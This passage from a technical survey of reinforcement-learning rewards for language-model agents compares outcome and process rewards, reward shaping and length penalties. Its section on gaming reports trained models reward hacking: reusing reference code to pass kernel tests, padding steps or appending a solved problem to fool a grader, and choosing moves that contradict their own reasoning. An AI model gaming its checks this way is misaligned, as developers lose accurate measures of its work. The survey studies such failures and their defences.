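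However, GiGPO scored 20 points higher than GRPO in familiar rooms without a judge. Most of GRPO's deficit therefore came from how it divided credit, and a better algorithm could recover much of that deficit from the same final rewards. This fits Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's conclusion that gaps between outcome and process supervision probably come from algorithms. GraphGPO's results also support this, though the agent had more information about its situation in those runs and the ALFWorld figure comes from a single run.

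DM-PRM's remaining advantage may come from knowledge the judge already had. Fan, Zheng and colleagues don't know what data the judge was trained on, and they also wrote instructions defining progress in each environment. They had to change how they compared steps on WebShop because the original method taught the agent to browse more and buy less.

Zhang shows formally that a judge that reads only the log of an episode may also be unable to tell whether an agent's choice helped or did harm, if something outside the log affected both the choice and the result. A developer can test this more reliably by returning the environment to the same state, trying a different action and comparing the results. This is possible in a text game, but rarely on a live website.

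In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared process and outcome rewards for training agents that search for documents to answer questions. In their process-reward method, ReasonRAG, GPT-4o explored many possible searches and answers for each question. They scored each step by how often its continuations reached the right answer, with a deduction for longer routes. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the better of two alternative steps.

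| Training | Questions used | Average exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitation of the preferred steps | about 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Outcome rewards | 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Outcome rewards | 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Step preferences (ReasonRAG) | about 5,000 | 34.5% |

ReasonRAG also slightly beat Search-R1, an agent trained with outcome rewards on 90,000 questions, which scored 32.8%. But ReasonRAG's step preferences came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, which explored 9,000 questions, of which 4,603 remained after filtering. The training algorithms also differed. Imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps helped little, so the comparisons between steps did contribute something. However, doubling the number of questions reduced the gap between outcome and step training from 13.2 points to 2.5. The experiment is also weak evidence about long episodes, because the questions in the step data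 took 2.7 rounds on average and never more than five.

### Whether model size, group size and compute reconcile the results

Pu and colleagues found that a simple final reward can train a strong agent, while Fan, Zheng and colleagues found that it left room for a large improvement. Their experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | CANOPY on AppWorld | DM-PRM and GRPO on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
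| Model size (parameters) | 14 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Success before training | 22.8% | 7.6% |
| Attempts per task in each step | 32 | 8 |
| Attempts in the whole run | 259,200 | 19,200 |
| Processor time | about 2,690 GPU-hours | about 25 to 70 GPU-hours |

The higher starting success rate made CANOPY's problem much easier. If all ALFWorld tasks were equally hard, a 7.6% success rate would produce mixed groups 47% of the time with 8 attempts per group and 92% of the time with 32. In the first round, 7 of 16 groups (44%) were mixed. More attempts per group would therefore probably have sped up GRPO's early learning. But the standard ALFWorld set-up uses groups of eight. *Back to the Definition* (2026), for example, uses that size for GRPO, GiGPO, GraphGPO and another method, so these comparisons don't show how GRPO would perform on ALFWorld with groups of 32.

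Groups in which every attempt fails can't fully explain GRPO's weaker results. GiGPO also depends on differences between outcomes, so it learns nothing useful about the task from those groups either, yet it did far better than GRPO with the same 8 attempts. Its advantage must come largely from dividing credit better when some attempts succeed. More attempts could help GRPO in those cases too, by averaging out the contradictory credit that Wang and colleagues measured, but would take more compute.

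BEACON's lead over GRPO on the long ALFWorld tasks shrank from 39.4 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 25.3 with the 7-billion-parameter model. It might shrink further with a model as large as CANOPY's, which is larger than both. Comparing scores on AppWorld doesn't settle whether finer credit helps, either. Earlier agents trained there with finer credit scored between 46% and 73%, below CANOPY, but they used different models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and different training set-ups.

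The existing evidence suggests that one final reward is enough for episodes of about 40 turns when the agent sometimes succeeds from the start and the developer can run many attempts. Finer credit can reach the same performance with less experience, which matters more as each episode takes more compute. At a success rate of 0.1%, the agent would need about 1,600 attempts for an 80% chance of solving a single task at least once, or almost 18 million tokens at CANOPY's average length. None of these experiments makes a fair comparison, which would train one model with and without step-level credit, with 8 and with 32 attempts per task, and keep the total number of attempts the same.

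Making better use of outcomes may reduce the computation needed. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the final reward from partial work. They use its predictions to score passages of 10,000 tokens without finishing every attempt. On written mathematical proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. But the algorithm relies on these predictions only after the model being trained has solved the problem at least once. If an agent never completes a task, the developer still has to provide easier versions, examples from a stronger model, or a judge that can recognize progress.

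## Which reward is easier to game, and how the two are combined

A judge that rewards progress can help train an agent that never completes its task, but it also gives the agent another score to exploit. Outcome checks can also wrongly pass a lucky guess, a shortcut or a result that tricks the test.

### Right answers by the wrong route

*Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task came with a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often reused the reference program instead of writing a kernel. It copied the code directly, put it inside error-handling code or inherited its method. These attempts earned a reward because the reference code produced the correct output.

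GRPO can spread this kind of cheating quickly on hard tasks. If the model can't yet write a working kernel, the attempts that cheat may be the only ones in their group that get any reward, so they receive a large advantage. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which took a subtler shortcut. When a task called for merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the simple ones and left the compute-heavy ones, which were worth optimizing, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

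An outcome reward can let the reasoning deteriorate even when the results are good. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to find the best move in chess positions. The models first learned to write their analysis in a fixed format, with several candidate moves and an estimated win rate for each, so that a program could check every claim against a chess engine. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the format and the quality of the chosen move.

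One of the models, Qwen3-8B, found the best move in 21.2% of positions before reinforcement learning and 53.4% after. But the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated highest fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. For the other model, a version of Llama, this share fell from 97.8% to 31.2%, so after training more than two-thirds of its choices contradicted its own analysis. The average error in the claimed win rates rose by 46% for Qwen and 112% for Llama. Uesato and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem in 2022, in models that reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

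Shortcuts can also reduce accuracy in web search. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents on questions that combine many clues, such as a request to name a film from facts about its director, its composer and the town where it was shot. An agent can find a film that fits one or two clues and never check the rest. With outcome rewards alone, the agents made fewer tool calls as training went on and tended to answer from the last few clues.

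This worked within the training limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. At that limit, reinforcement learning raised the larger agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, from 12.2% to 16.0%. But with 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.9% after reinforcement learning. Results on three other benchmarks were mixed at the higher limit.

### Steps that earn credit and lead nowhere

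Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 14-billion-parameter grader to check each step of a mathematical solution in writing and then give a verdict on the whole. They used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter model and tried several ways of turning its judgments into a reward. One was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the grader, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 if not. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one of five steps is wrong, the first term is worth 0.32. If the model spreads the four sound steps over 19, it is worth 0.38, although the mistake is still there. The training reward rose steadily, but test accuracy was the lowest of all the reward designs they compared.

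When another design divided each step's score by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into a single step. Before the researchers added strict format rules, the model also learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The grader assessed the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. This trick fooled the grader's verdict on the whole solution, so it counts against learned graders in general, as DeepSeek's objection did.

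*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related failure when training adds up the step scores. The grader scored "thinking" steps much higher than others, so the model wrote more of them and fewer steps that risked a wrong solution. With a different baseline, the model wrote only one step.

The model's incentives depend on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose a grader gives each of a solution's four steps 0.9. The model could add four empty steps that score 0.99 each, or merge the original four into one step that scores 0.9.

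| Rule for combining scores | Four steps | With four empty steps added | Merged into one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.60 | 7.56 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing or averaging step scores favors padding, while multiplying them favors merging steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this also favors fewer steps. *Stop Summation* recommends using the lowest step score, which neither padding nor merging improves in this example. But no rule for combining scores helps if the grader overrates persuasive nonsense. The textbook warns that rewarding plausible steps can teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.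 Rewarding visible reasoning for how it looks can also make it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

Measuring both rewards can reveal gaming. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge responses and write critiques like those of human reviewers. The process reward at first measured how many of the reviewers' points the critique covered, so the model wrote far too many points. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes surplus points, but late in training the model began to repeat identical points, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. They fixed this by having the judge check for repetition first.

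Step rewards look easier to game than an exact check of the answer, because the model decides how many steps to write, where each one begins and how it is worded. It has much less influence over whether its answer matches a known number. But the advantage of outcome rewards depends on a good check. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement with the most common of 16 answers instead of a known answer, training collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

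A learned grader can also work well with enough precautions. With the format rules in place, Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the grader's final verdict, which it gave after checking the steps. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training with known answers. The lead is modest, and on each of the two AIME tests it is one question out of 30.

### A bonus that pays nothing for going in circles

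Some step rewards are safe by construction. Suppose a software-repair agent has three possible states. In state A it has done nothing, in B it has found the bug, and in C it has written a fix. From C it can submit the fix and earn 1, or delete its work and return to A. To encourage progress, the developer adds 0.2 for every move forward.

An agent that completes both steps and submits earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 in three actions. An agent that completes both steps, deletes its work and starts again earns 0.4 each time. If the limit is 30 actions, it can do this ten times and earn 4.0 without submitting anything, even though every bonus was for real progress at the time.

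Potential-based shaping removes this incentive by charging for lost progress. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trace the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The developer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this bonus whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

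Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. With potentials of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for A, B and C, and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bonuses are as follows.

| Move | Naive bonus | Shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B to C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C back to A | 0 | −0.4 |
| C to the end, by submitting | 0 | −0.4 |
| One full lap | 0.4 | 0 |

Ten laps now earn nothing, while going straight through and submitting earns 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 1 = 1, the same as the outcome reward alone. This works for any choice of potentials because the terms in the middle cancel:

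$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. The final potential must be zero even if the agent runs out of time. Otherwise, an agent could earn a bonus by stopping in state C without submitting.

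The same cancellation limits what shaping can do. Basic GRPO compares the total rewards of attempts that start from the same state, so a shaped bonus adds the same amount to each and has no effect. Shaping only helps an algorithm that credits each action separately. If the algorithm credits an action with all the reward that follows, then without discounting the action gets the final reward minus the potential of the state in which the agent took it. This is the simplest form of PPO's advantage, with the potential replacing the second model's prediction. A good potential can therefore make learning faster and less noisy, but the outcome reward still determines which behavior is best.

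### When step rewards preserve the best actions

Shaping is one way to keep step rewards from changing the best policy. Wu, Wang and Yao give the general condition. At each point in an episode, find the actions that allow the highest total process reward from there on, and the actions that allow the best expected outcome. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the condition is

$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

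Every action that is best for the process reward must also be best for the outcome, but the reward values can be very different. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. Process totals of 12 for the better action and 3 for the worse one satisfy the condition, but swapping the totals violates it. A tie also violates it, because the agent might then choose the worse action.

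The condition concerns totals, so a judge can be right about every step and still violate it, as happens with the naive bonus in the software example. Wu and colleagues also show how much error is tolerable. If every inferior action is at least 0.1 worse for the outcome, errors smaller than 0.05 in the process totals can't make an inferior action look best.

The researchers tested the condition in a small artificial task, in which an agent has to guess a hidden answer and can first pay to consult tools that give imperfect clues. The optimal policy can be computed exactly, so they could measure how close each trained agent came to it. Agents trained on the outcome behaved most like the optimal policy, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. Agents trained with a shaped process reward also behaved much like the optimal policy, even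 when some distortion was added to the reward.

The researchers then varied the weight given to later progress when scoring each action, from 0 (only immediate progress counted) to 1 (later progress counted in full). The agents switched from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the planner between weights of 0.5 and 0.7. Violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising the weight further changed little. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and rewards for immediate progress.

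MONA deliberately gives later rewards no weight, so it can violate this condition unless the overseer's approval captures each action's long-term value. Its designers accept that because the condition protects whatever the outcome reward favors, even cheating. In *Kevin*'s early training, for example, a step reward that perfectly preserved the best actions would also have preserved copying the reference program. The condition also describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Wu and colleagues used small tasks and hand-written step rewards, and they don't claim their results extend to learned graders.

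### Adding step scores to the outcome

Developers usually can't check the ordering condition on a real task, because they would have to know the best action at every point. In practice they use simpler safeguards, or none, when they combine the rewards.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, simply add the two. After each action, a judge model looks at what happened next, such as a tool's output or a change on the screen, and votes +1, 0 or −1. It votes $m$ times, and the reward for the step is the outcome $o$ plus the average vote:

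$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a well-rated step in a failed attempt can receive a reward of 1 while a badly rated step in a successful one receives 0. This is useful when the judge is right, but nothing limits the damage when it is wrong. In the experiments, agents trained with the combined reward did better than those trained on the outcome alone. An agent that used tools to solve AIME problems scored 0.25 instead of 0.19 after 250 training steps, and an agent that operated a graphical interface scored 0.33 instead of 0.31 after 120. The researchers evaluated the second agent on tasks from its training set, so its small gain is weak evidence of improvement on new tasks.

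Fixed rules are harder to game with persuasive wording than a judge model is. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to check, for instance, whether a cited passage appears in its source or an equation is numerically correct. The total reward is $wE + (1-w)P$, where the outcome $E$ and the process score $P$ both lie between 0 and 1. For the first 50 updates $w$ is 1, so only the outcome counts. After that, the algorithm draws $w$ at random for each task. When it draws 0.2, a wrong answer that passes every check gets a reward of 0.8, and a right answer that passes none gets 0.2. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 60.18% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, against 57.73% with ordinary GRPO.

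Kim and colleagues also reward claims that a program can check, but they always keep the reward for the answer. Their method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), uses

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ measures the accuracy of one kind of claim, such as the win rate of a chess move. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong most often. In chess, VPS matched the accuracy of outcome-only training, and both models then chose the move they had rated highest about 98% of the time. The researchers repeated the comparison on grade-school mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

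| Training | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic in the steps | Answer agrees with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Examples, then outcome rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Examples, then VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, outcome rewards degraded the arithmetic in the steps, but these figures show a slight improvement. Agreement between the reasoning and the answer got worse. VPS greatly improved the reasoning but barely changed the number of correct answers, much like process supervision in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. VPS is therefore most useful when people need the reasoning as well as the answer. It requires a task whose intermediate claims a program can check, and examples that teach the model to state those claims in a fixed format.

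### Paying for good steps only when the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues protect the outcome more strictly in their search agents. A language model first breaks each question into single facts that the answer must satisfy. A fact counts only if the agent names the people, places or things involved, cites web pages that support it and connects it to the final answer through other supported facts. The reward, called CaRR, is the share of facts that meet these conditions. The full reward for an attempt is

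$$R = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,O\,\hat{C}$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{C}$ is the attempt's share of facts divided by the highest share in its group. Suppose a question has ten facts. A correct attempt that establishes eight earns 1.0, a correct attempt that establishes four earns 0.85, and a wrong attempt that establishes six earns nothing.

The following scores for the 4-billion-parameter agent are averages over four search benchmarks, with up to 128,000 tokens per attempt.

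| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 28.7% |
| CaRR for correct attempts | 36.6% |
| The same, without the check that facts connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| CaRR for all attempts | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, the agent learned to find people or places that fitted a fact but had nothing to do with its answer. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the average to 32.4%, perhaps because the higher weight distracted the agent from finding the right answer.

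Rewarding facts in wrong attempts made the agent perform worse than using outcome rewards alone. If the weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, every correct attempt still received a higher reward than every wrong one, so ranking correct attempts above wrong ones isn't enough. When few attempts in a group are correct, a wrong attempt that establishes some facts can score above the group's average. Training then reinforces everything in it, including the wrong answer. But because CaRR doesn't reward wrong attempts, the agent learns nothing from it when every attempt in a group fails.

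### Limiting how much a step can cost

FAULT, the method introduced in *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), learns from groups of failures. The agent reviews each finished attempt, knowing whether it succeeded, and lists the errors. For each error, the agent names a type and quotes the step where it happened, and a program checks the quote. FAULT then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training never updates the agent on the text of its reviews, so the agent has no direct way to learn to report fewer errors.

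The penalty for an attempt is

$$P = \lambda \cdot \min\left(1,\; \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T}\right)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of errors of type $k$, $w_k$ is the cost of that type, from 0 to 1, and $T$ is the number of steps. FAULT divides the penalty among the steps with errors. For example, if a ten-step attempt has an error of cost 1 at step 4 and one of cost 0.5 at step 9, the sum is 0.15. With $\lambda = 0.8$ the penalty is 0.12, of which step 4 gets 0.08 and step 9 gets 0.04. A cap keeps the total below the gap between the rewards for success and failure, so a flawed success still scores above a failure.

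Dividing by $T$ prevents longer attempts from being penalized more just because they contain more errors. In principle it also encourages padding, as in *ScalePRM*, because harmless extra steps lower the error rate. There was no sign of padding in ALFWorld, where attempts averaged about 12 steps at the end of training, compared with about 22 for GRPO.

FAULT had a usable training signal in 95% of ALFWorld groups, compared with 41% for GRPO. It was also better at penalizing the decisive step than methods that use only outcomes, though it usually penalized a different one most. In 82 of 300 failed attempts, the step it penalized most was the one an independent judge considered decisive, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

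CaRR's results suggest that rewarding failed attempts for partial success is risky, while FAULT's suggest that comparing failures can help. This may be because FAULT penalizes particular steps, whereas CaRR raises or lowers the score of the whole attempt. An earlier version of FAULT that spread the penalty over every step reached 77.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 91.0% for the final version, but the two versions also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

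The benefit also varied widely between tasks. These results are for a 4-billion-parameter model, and both methods started from the model that had learned to diagnose errors.

| Task | Maximum steps | GRPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success rate | 30 | 71.6% | 91.0% |
| WebShop, average score | 15 | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| Search questions, exact match | 4 | 45.7% | 43.8% |

FAULT helped most on tasks where episodes could be longest and slightly hurt performance where they were shortest. A four-step episode leaves little doubt about where a mistake happened, so step-level penalties may add more noise than information. But the tasks differ in much more than length, and on WebShop, FAULT used a training score that gives partial credit, while GRPO did not.

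## How length penalties work when a model writes a single answer

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a model can think right up to the length limit without lowering its score. But the developer pays for every token, and the user has to wait. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of length penalties, reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 took 93 seconds per AIME problem on average before training for brevity and 24 seconds after. In about 85 seconds, the trained model could make 256 attempts at a problem in parallel, and at least one was correct on 83% of the problems.

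Some of the extra length is waste. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, reports repetitive reasoning, duplicated answers and a failure to stop. Before adding any length penalty, the developers trained the model with a reward model that gave lower scores for these and other faults. Its responses to programming problems shrank from about 25,900 tokens to 15,200, while accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.1%.

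Longer reasoning can also improve accuracy. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to long training runs to estimate the accuracy each would eventually reach. Raising an 8-billion-parameter model's limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but raised that estimate from 61.0% to 64.5%. A token count doesn't show whether a check was useful, so every length penalty risks discouraging useful checks along with pointless ones.

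### Length pressure hidden in the loss

Even without a length penalty, training can favour long or short answers, because the original GRPO objective divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token carries a weight of −0.001 in the short answer and −0.0001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours the short ones.

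Liu and colleagues, who found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model, argue that this bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer, which others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by length or by the standard deviation. With this change, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training code, where it does no harm because every training text has the same length.

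*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training pushes a model toward shorter responses when its accuracy is high and longer ones when its accuracy is low. *RL in Name Only* (2025) supports the idea that failures increase length, since a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

The size of the effect is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes it as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that weighting all tokens equally added only one point on AIME, though it also made training more stable.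 Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of averaging mostly affects how fast a model improves, not how good it eventually becomes. The bias is unlikely to explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, since accuracy rose along with length.

### How a small penalty becomes a large one

An explicit penalty changes the reward itself. One early rule, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (2025), compares the lengths of the answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ has length $\ell_i$, and the shortest and longest answers in the group have lengths $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, then

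$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives $\lambda_i$ on top of its ordinary reward, and a wrong one receives the smaller of $\lambda_i$ and 0. A weight scales both amounts. For correct answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, $\lambda_i$ is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. Short wrong answers get no bonus, so the model can't gain by guessing quickly. But $\lambda_i$ is always 0.5 for the shortest answer and −0.5 for the longest, so a 20-token difference between them counts as much as an 8,000-token difference.

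GRPO can create the same problem from a length penalty that looks negligible. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly four times, with length penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The mean reward is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.011.

| Penalty | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
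| 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.45 | −0.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | −1.34 | −0.015 |

If two of the attempts had been right and two wrong, with no length penalty, the advantages would have been 1 and −1. The model therefore gets at least as strong a push to be brief as it would have got to be right. Making all the penalties ten times smaller leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. A developer who finds the penalty too harsh therefore can't soften it by lowering its weight in groups like this one, where rewards differ only by the length penalty.

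A single wrong answer in the group removes the distortion. With rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, the advantages are about 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, so length hardly matters. The pressure to be brief is therefore amplified on problems that the model always solves, where short answers are most desirable. But habits learned on easy problems can carry over to hard ones, and groups with only correct answers become more common as the model improves. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the pressure is also amplified when every attempt fails, and the model learns to give up early on the hardest problems.

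Developers can avoid the amplification by skipping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which includes many problems with both right and wrong answers.

### What to do with answers that hit the limit

Every training run has a maximum answer length, and an answer that reaches it usually counts as a failure. This rule, called truncation, is the simplest length penalty. *DAPO* argues that it can penalize sound reasoning just for being long, and describes two remedies.

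One is overlong masking, which leaves unfinished answers out of the update. The other is a penalty that begins shortly before the limit. *DAPO* lets answers reach 16,384 tokens freely and then increases the deduction over the next 4,096:

$$R_{\text{length}}(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\[2pt] -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

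A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the deduction. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that finishes exactly at the limit earns 0. This is still more than any wrong answer can earn, so shortening a correct answer never raises the reward if it makes the answer wrong.

Masking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 30% to 36%, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. ByteDance's researchers added their changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the earlier ones. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both remedies on a 3-billion-parameter model with the number puzzle Countdown and found neither effective. Masking produced the longest answers of the methods compared, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration and performance.

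The long answers suggest a weakness of masking. Training makes wrong answers less likely but does nothing to unfinished ones, so when the model can't solve a problem, it can avoid a penalty by rambling until it reaches the length limit instead of giving an answer.

### Training under a tight limit

Liu, Dong and colleagues kept plain truncation and asked why it had hurt accuracy in earlier work. They trained the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens, although its AIME answers averaged more than 13,000. At first, all 16 attempts failed on about half of the problems, mostly because none finished within the limit, so those problems provided no training signal. Later, the model solved about 40% of the problems in every attempt, and those problems provided no signal either. Its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, and with ordinary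 GRPO its accuracy kept falling.

The researchers say the model overfitted to easy problems. But in their formula, a group of attempts with identical rewards produces no update, so it can't shorten answers directly. A likelier cause of the shorter answers is that the model then learns only from the other groups, where an attempt often succeeds simply because it finished in time.

Their recipe, DLER, makes three changes to the training algorithm and leaves the penalty alone:

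- It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps.
- It raises the cap on how far one update can increase a token's probability. The old cap affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning.
- It discards problems on which every attempt gets the same reward, and samples others until the batch is full.

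With all three changes, answers first became much shorter and then grew again to make use of the limit.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after DLER | Tokens before | Tokens after DLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |

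Much of the saving came from wrong answers. On AIME, their average length fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131, while that of correct answers fell from 245 to 108. The researchers also tried more elaborate penalties with the same recipe. These gave different balances between length and accuracy, but none gave both shorter answers and higher accuracy than truncation. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, because the model stops writing at the limit.

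The limit may still have held accuracy back, because these results compare the trained model with the model before DLER, and the same amount of training without a tight limit might have improved accuracy more. A stronger 8-billion-parameter model did lose accuracy on AIME, from 66.4% to 63.5%, when the researchers trained it with a limit of 6,000 tokens. They attribute the loss to the public training problems, which may have been too easy for that model. They restored the AIME score and kept most of the reduction in length by taking the largest quarter of the changes training made to the model's weights, scaling them down by 30%, and adding them to the original model.

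Tight length limits can make training unstable. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, this usually happened once 10% to 15% of answers hit the limit, partly because unfinished answers left fewer useful attempts in each batch. DLER began with a much larger share of unfinished answers but remained stable, possibly because it refills the batch.

Khatri and colleagues prefer to interrupt the model. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the training system inserts a sentence saying that time is up, and the model has to give its final answer. Long attempts therefore usually end with an answer the verifier can check. They also tried replacing the interruptions with a penalty like *DAPO*'s, applied only to correct answers (a success-gated penalty). After 16,000 GPU-hours of training, the penalty had done no better. The test used one 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and both methods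 acted only on answers near the limit, so it is weak evidence about penalties meant to shorten ordinary answers.

Putting several problems in one attempt is another way to keep a training signal under a tight limit. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model three problems to solve in sequence within 8,000 tokens and rewarded the share it got right. If four attempts all reach the limit after solving 0, 1, 2 and 1 problems, their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The mean is 1/3, so one attempt has a positive advantage and one a negative, even though none finished. The method doesn't penalize tokens separately, but wasting them on one problem leaves fewer for the next. Overlong masking would defeat this method because it discards unfinished attempts.

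The method used 82% fewer tokens per training step than ordinary GRPO with a 32,000-token limit when training a 4-billion-parameter model, and 79% fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one. Training raised average accuracy on nine mathematics tests from 75.3% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger. But Yang and colleagues don't compare these results with the accuracy of models trained under the 32,000-token limit, so it is unknown whether the method needs fewer tokens overall to reach a given accuracy.

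### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A fixed limit treats a sum and an olympiad problem alike. Several developers therefore relax the penalty on problems that the model finds hard. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* gives each problem $q$ a budget $b_q$, the median length of correct answers that earlier versions of the model wrote. The reward for an answer of length $\ell$ is

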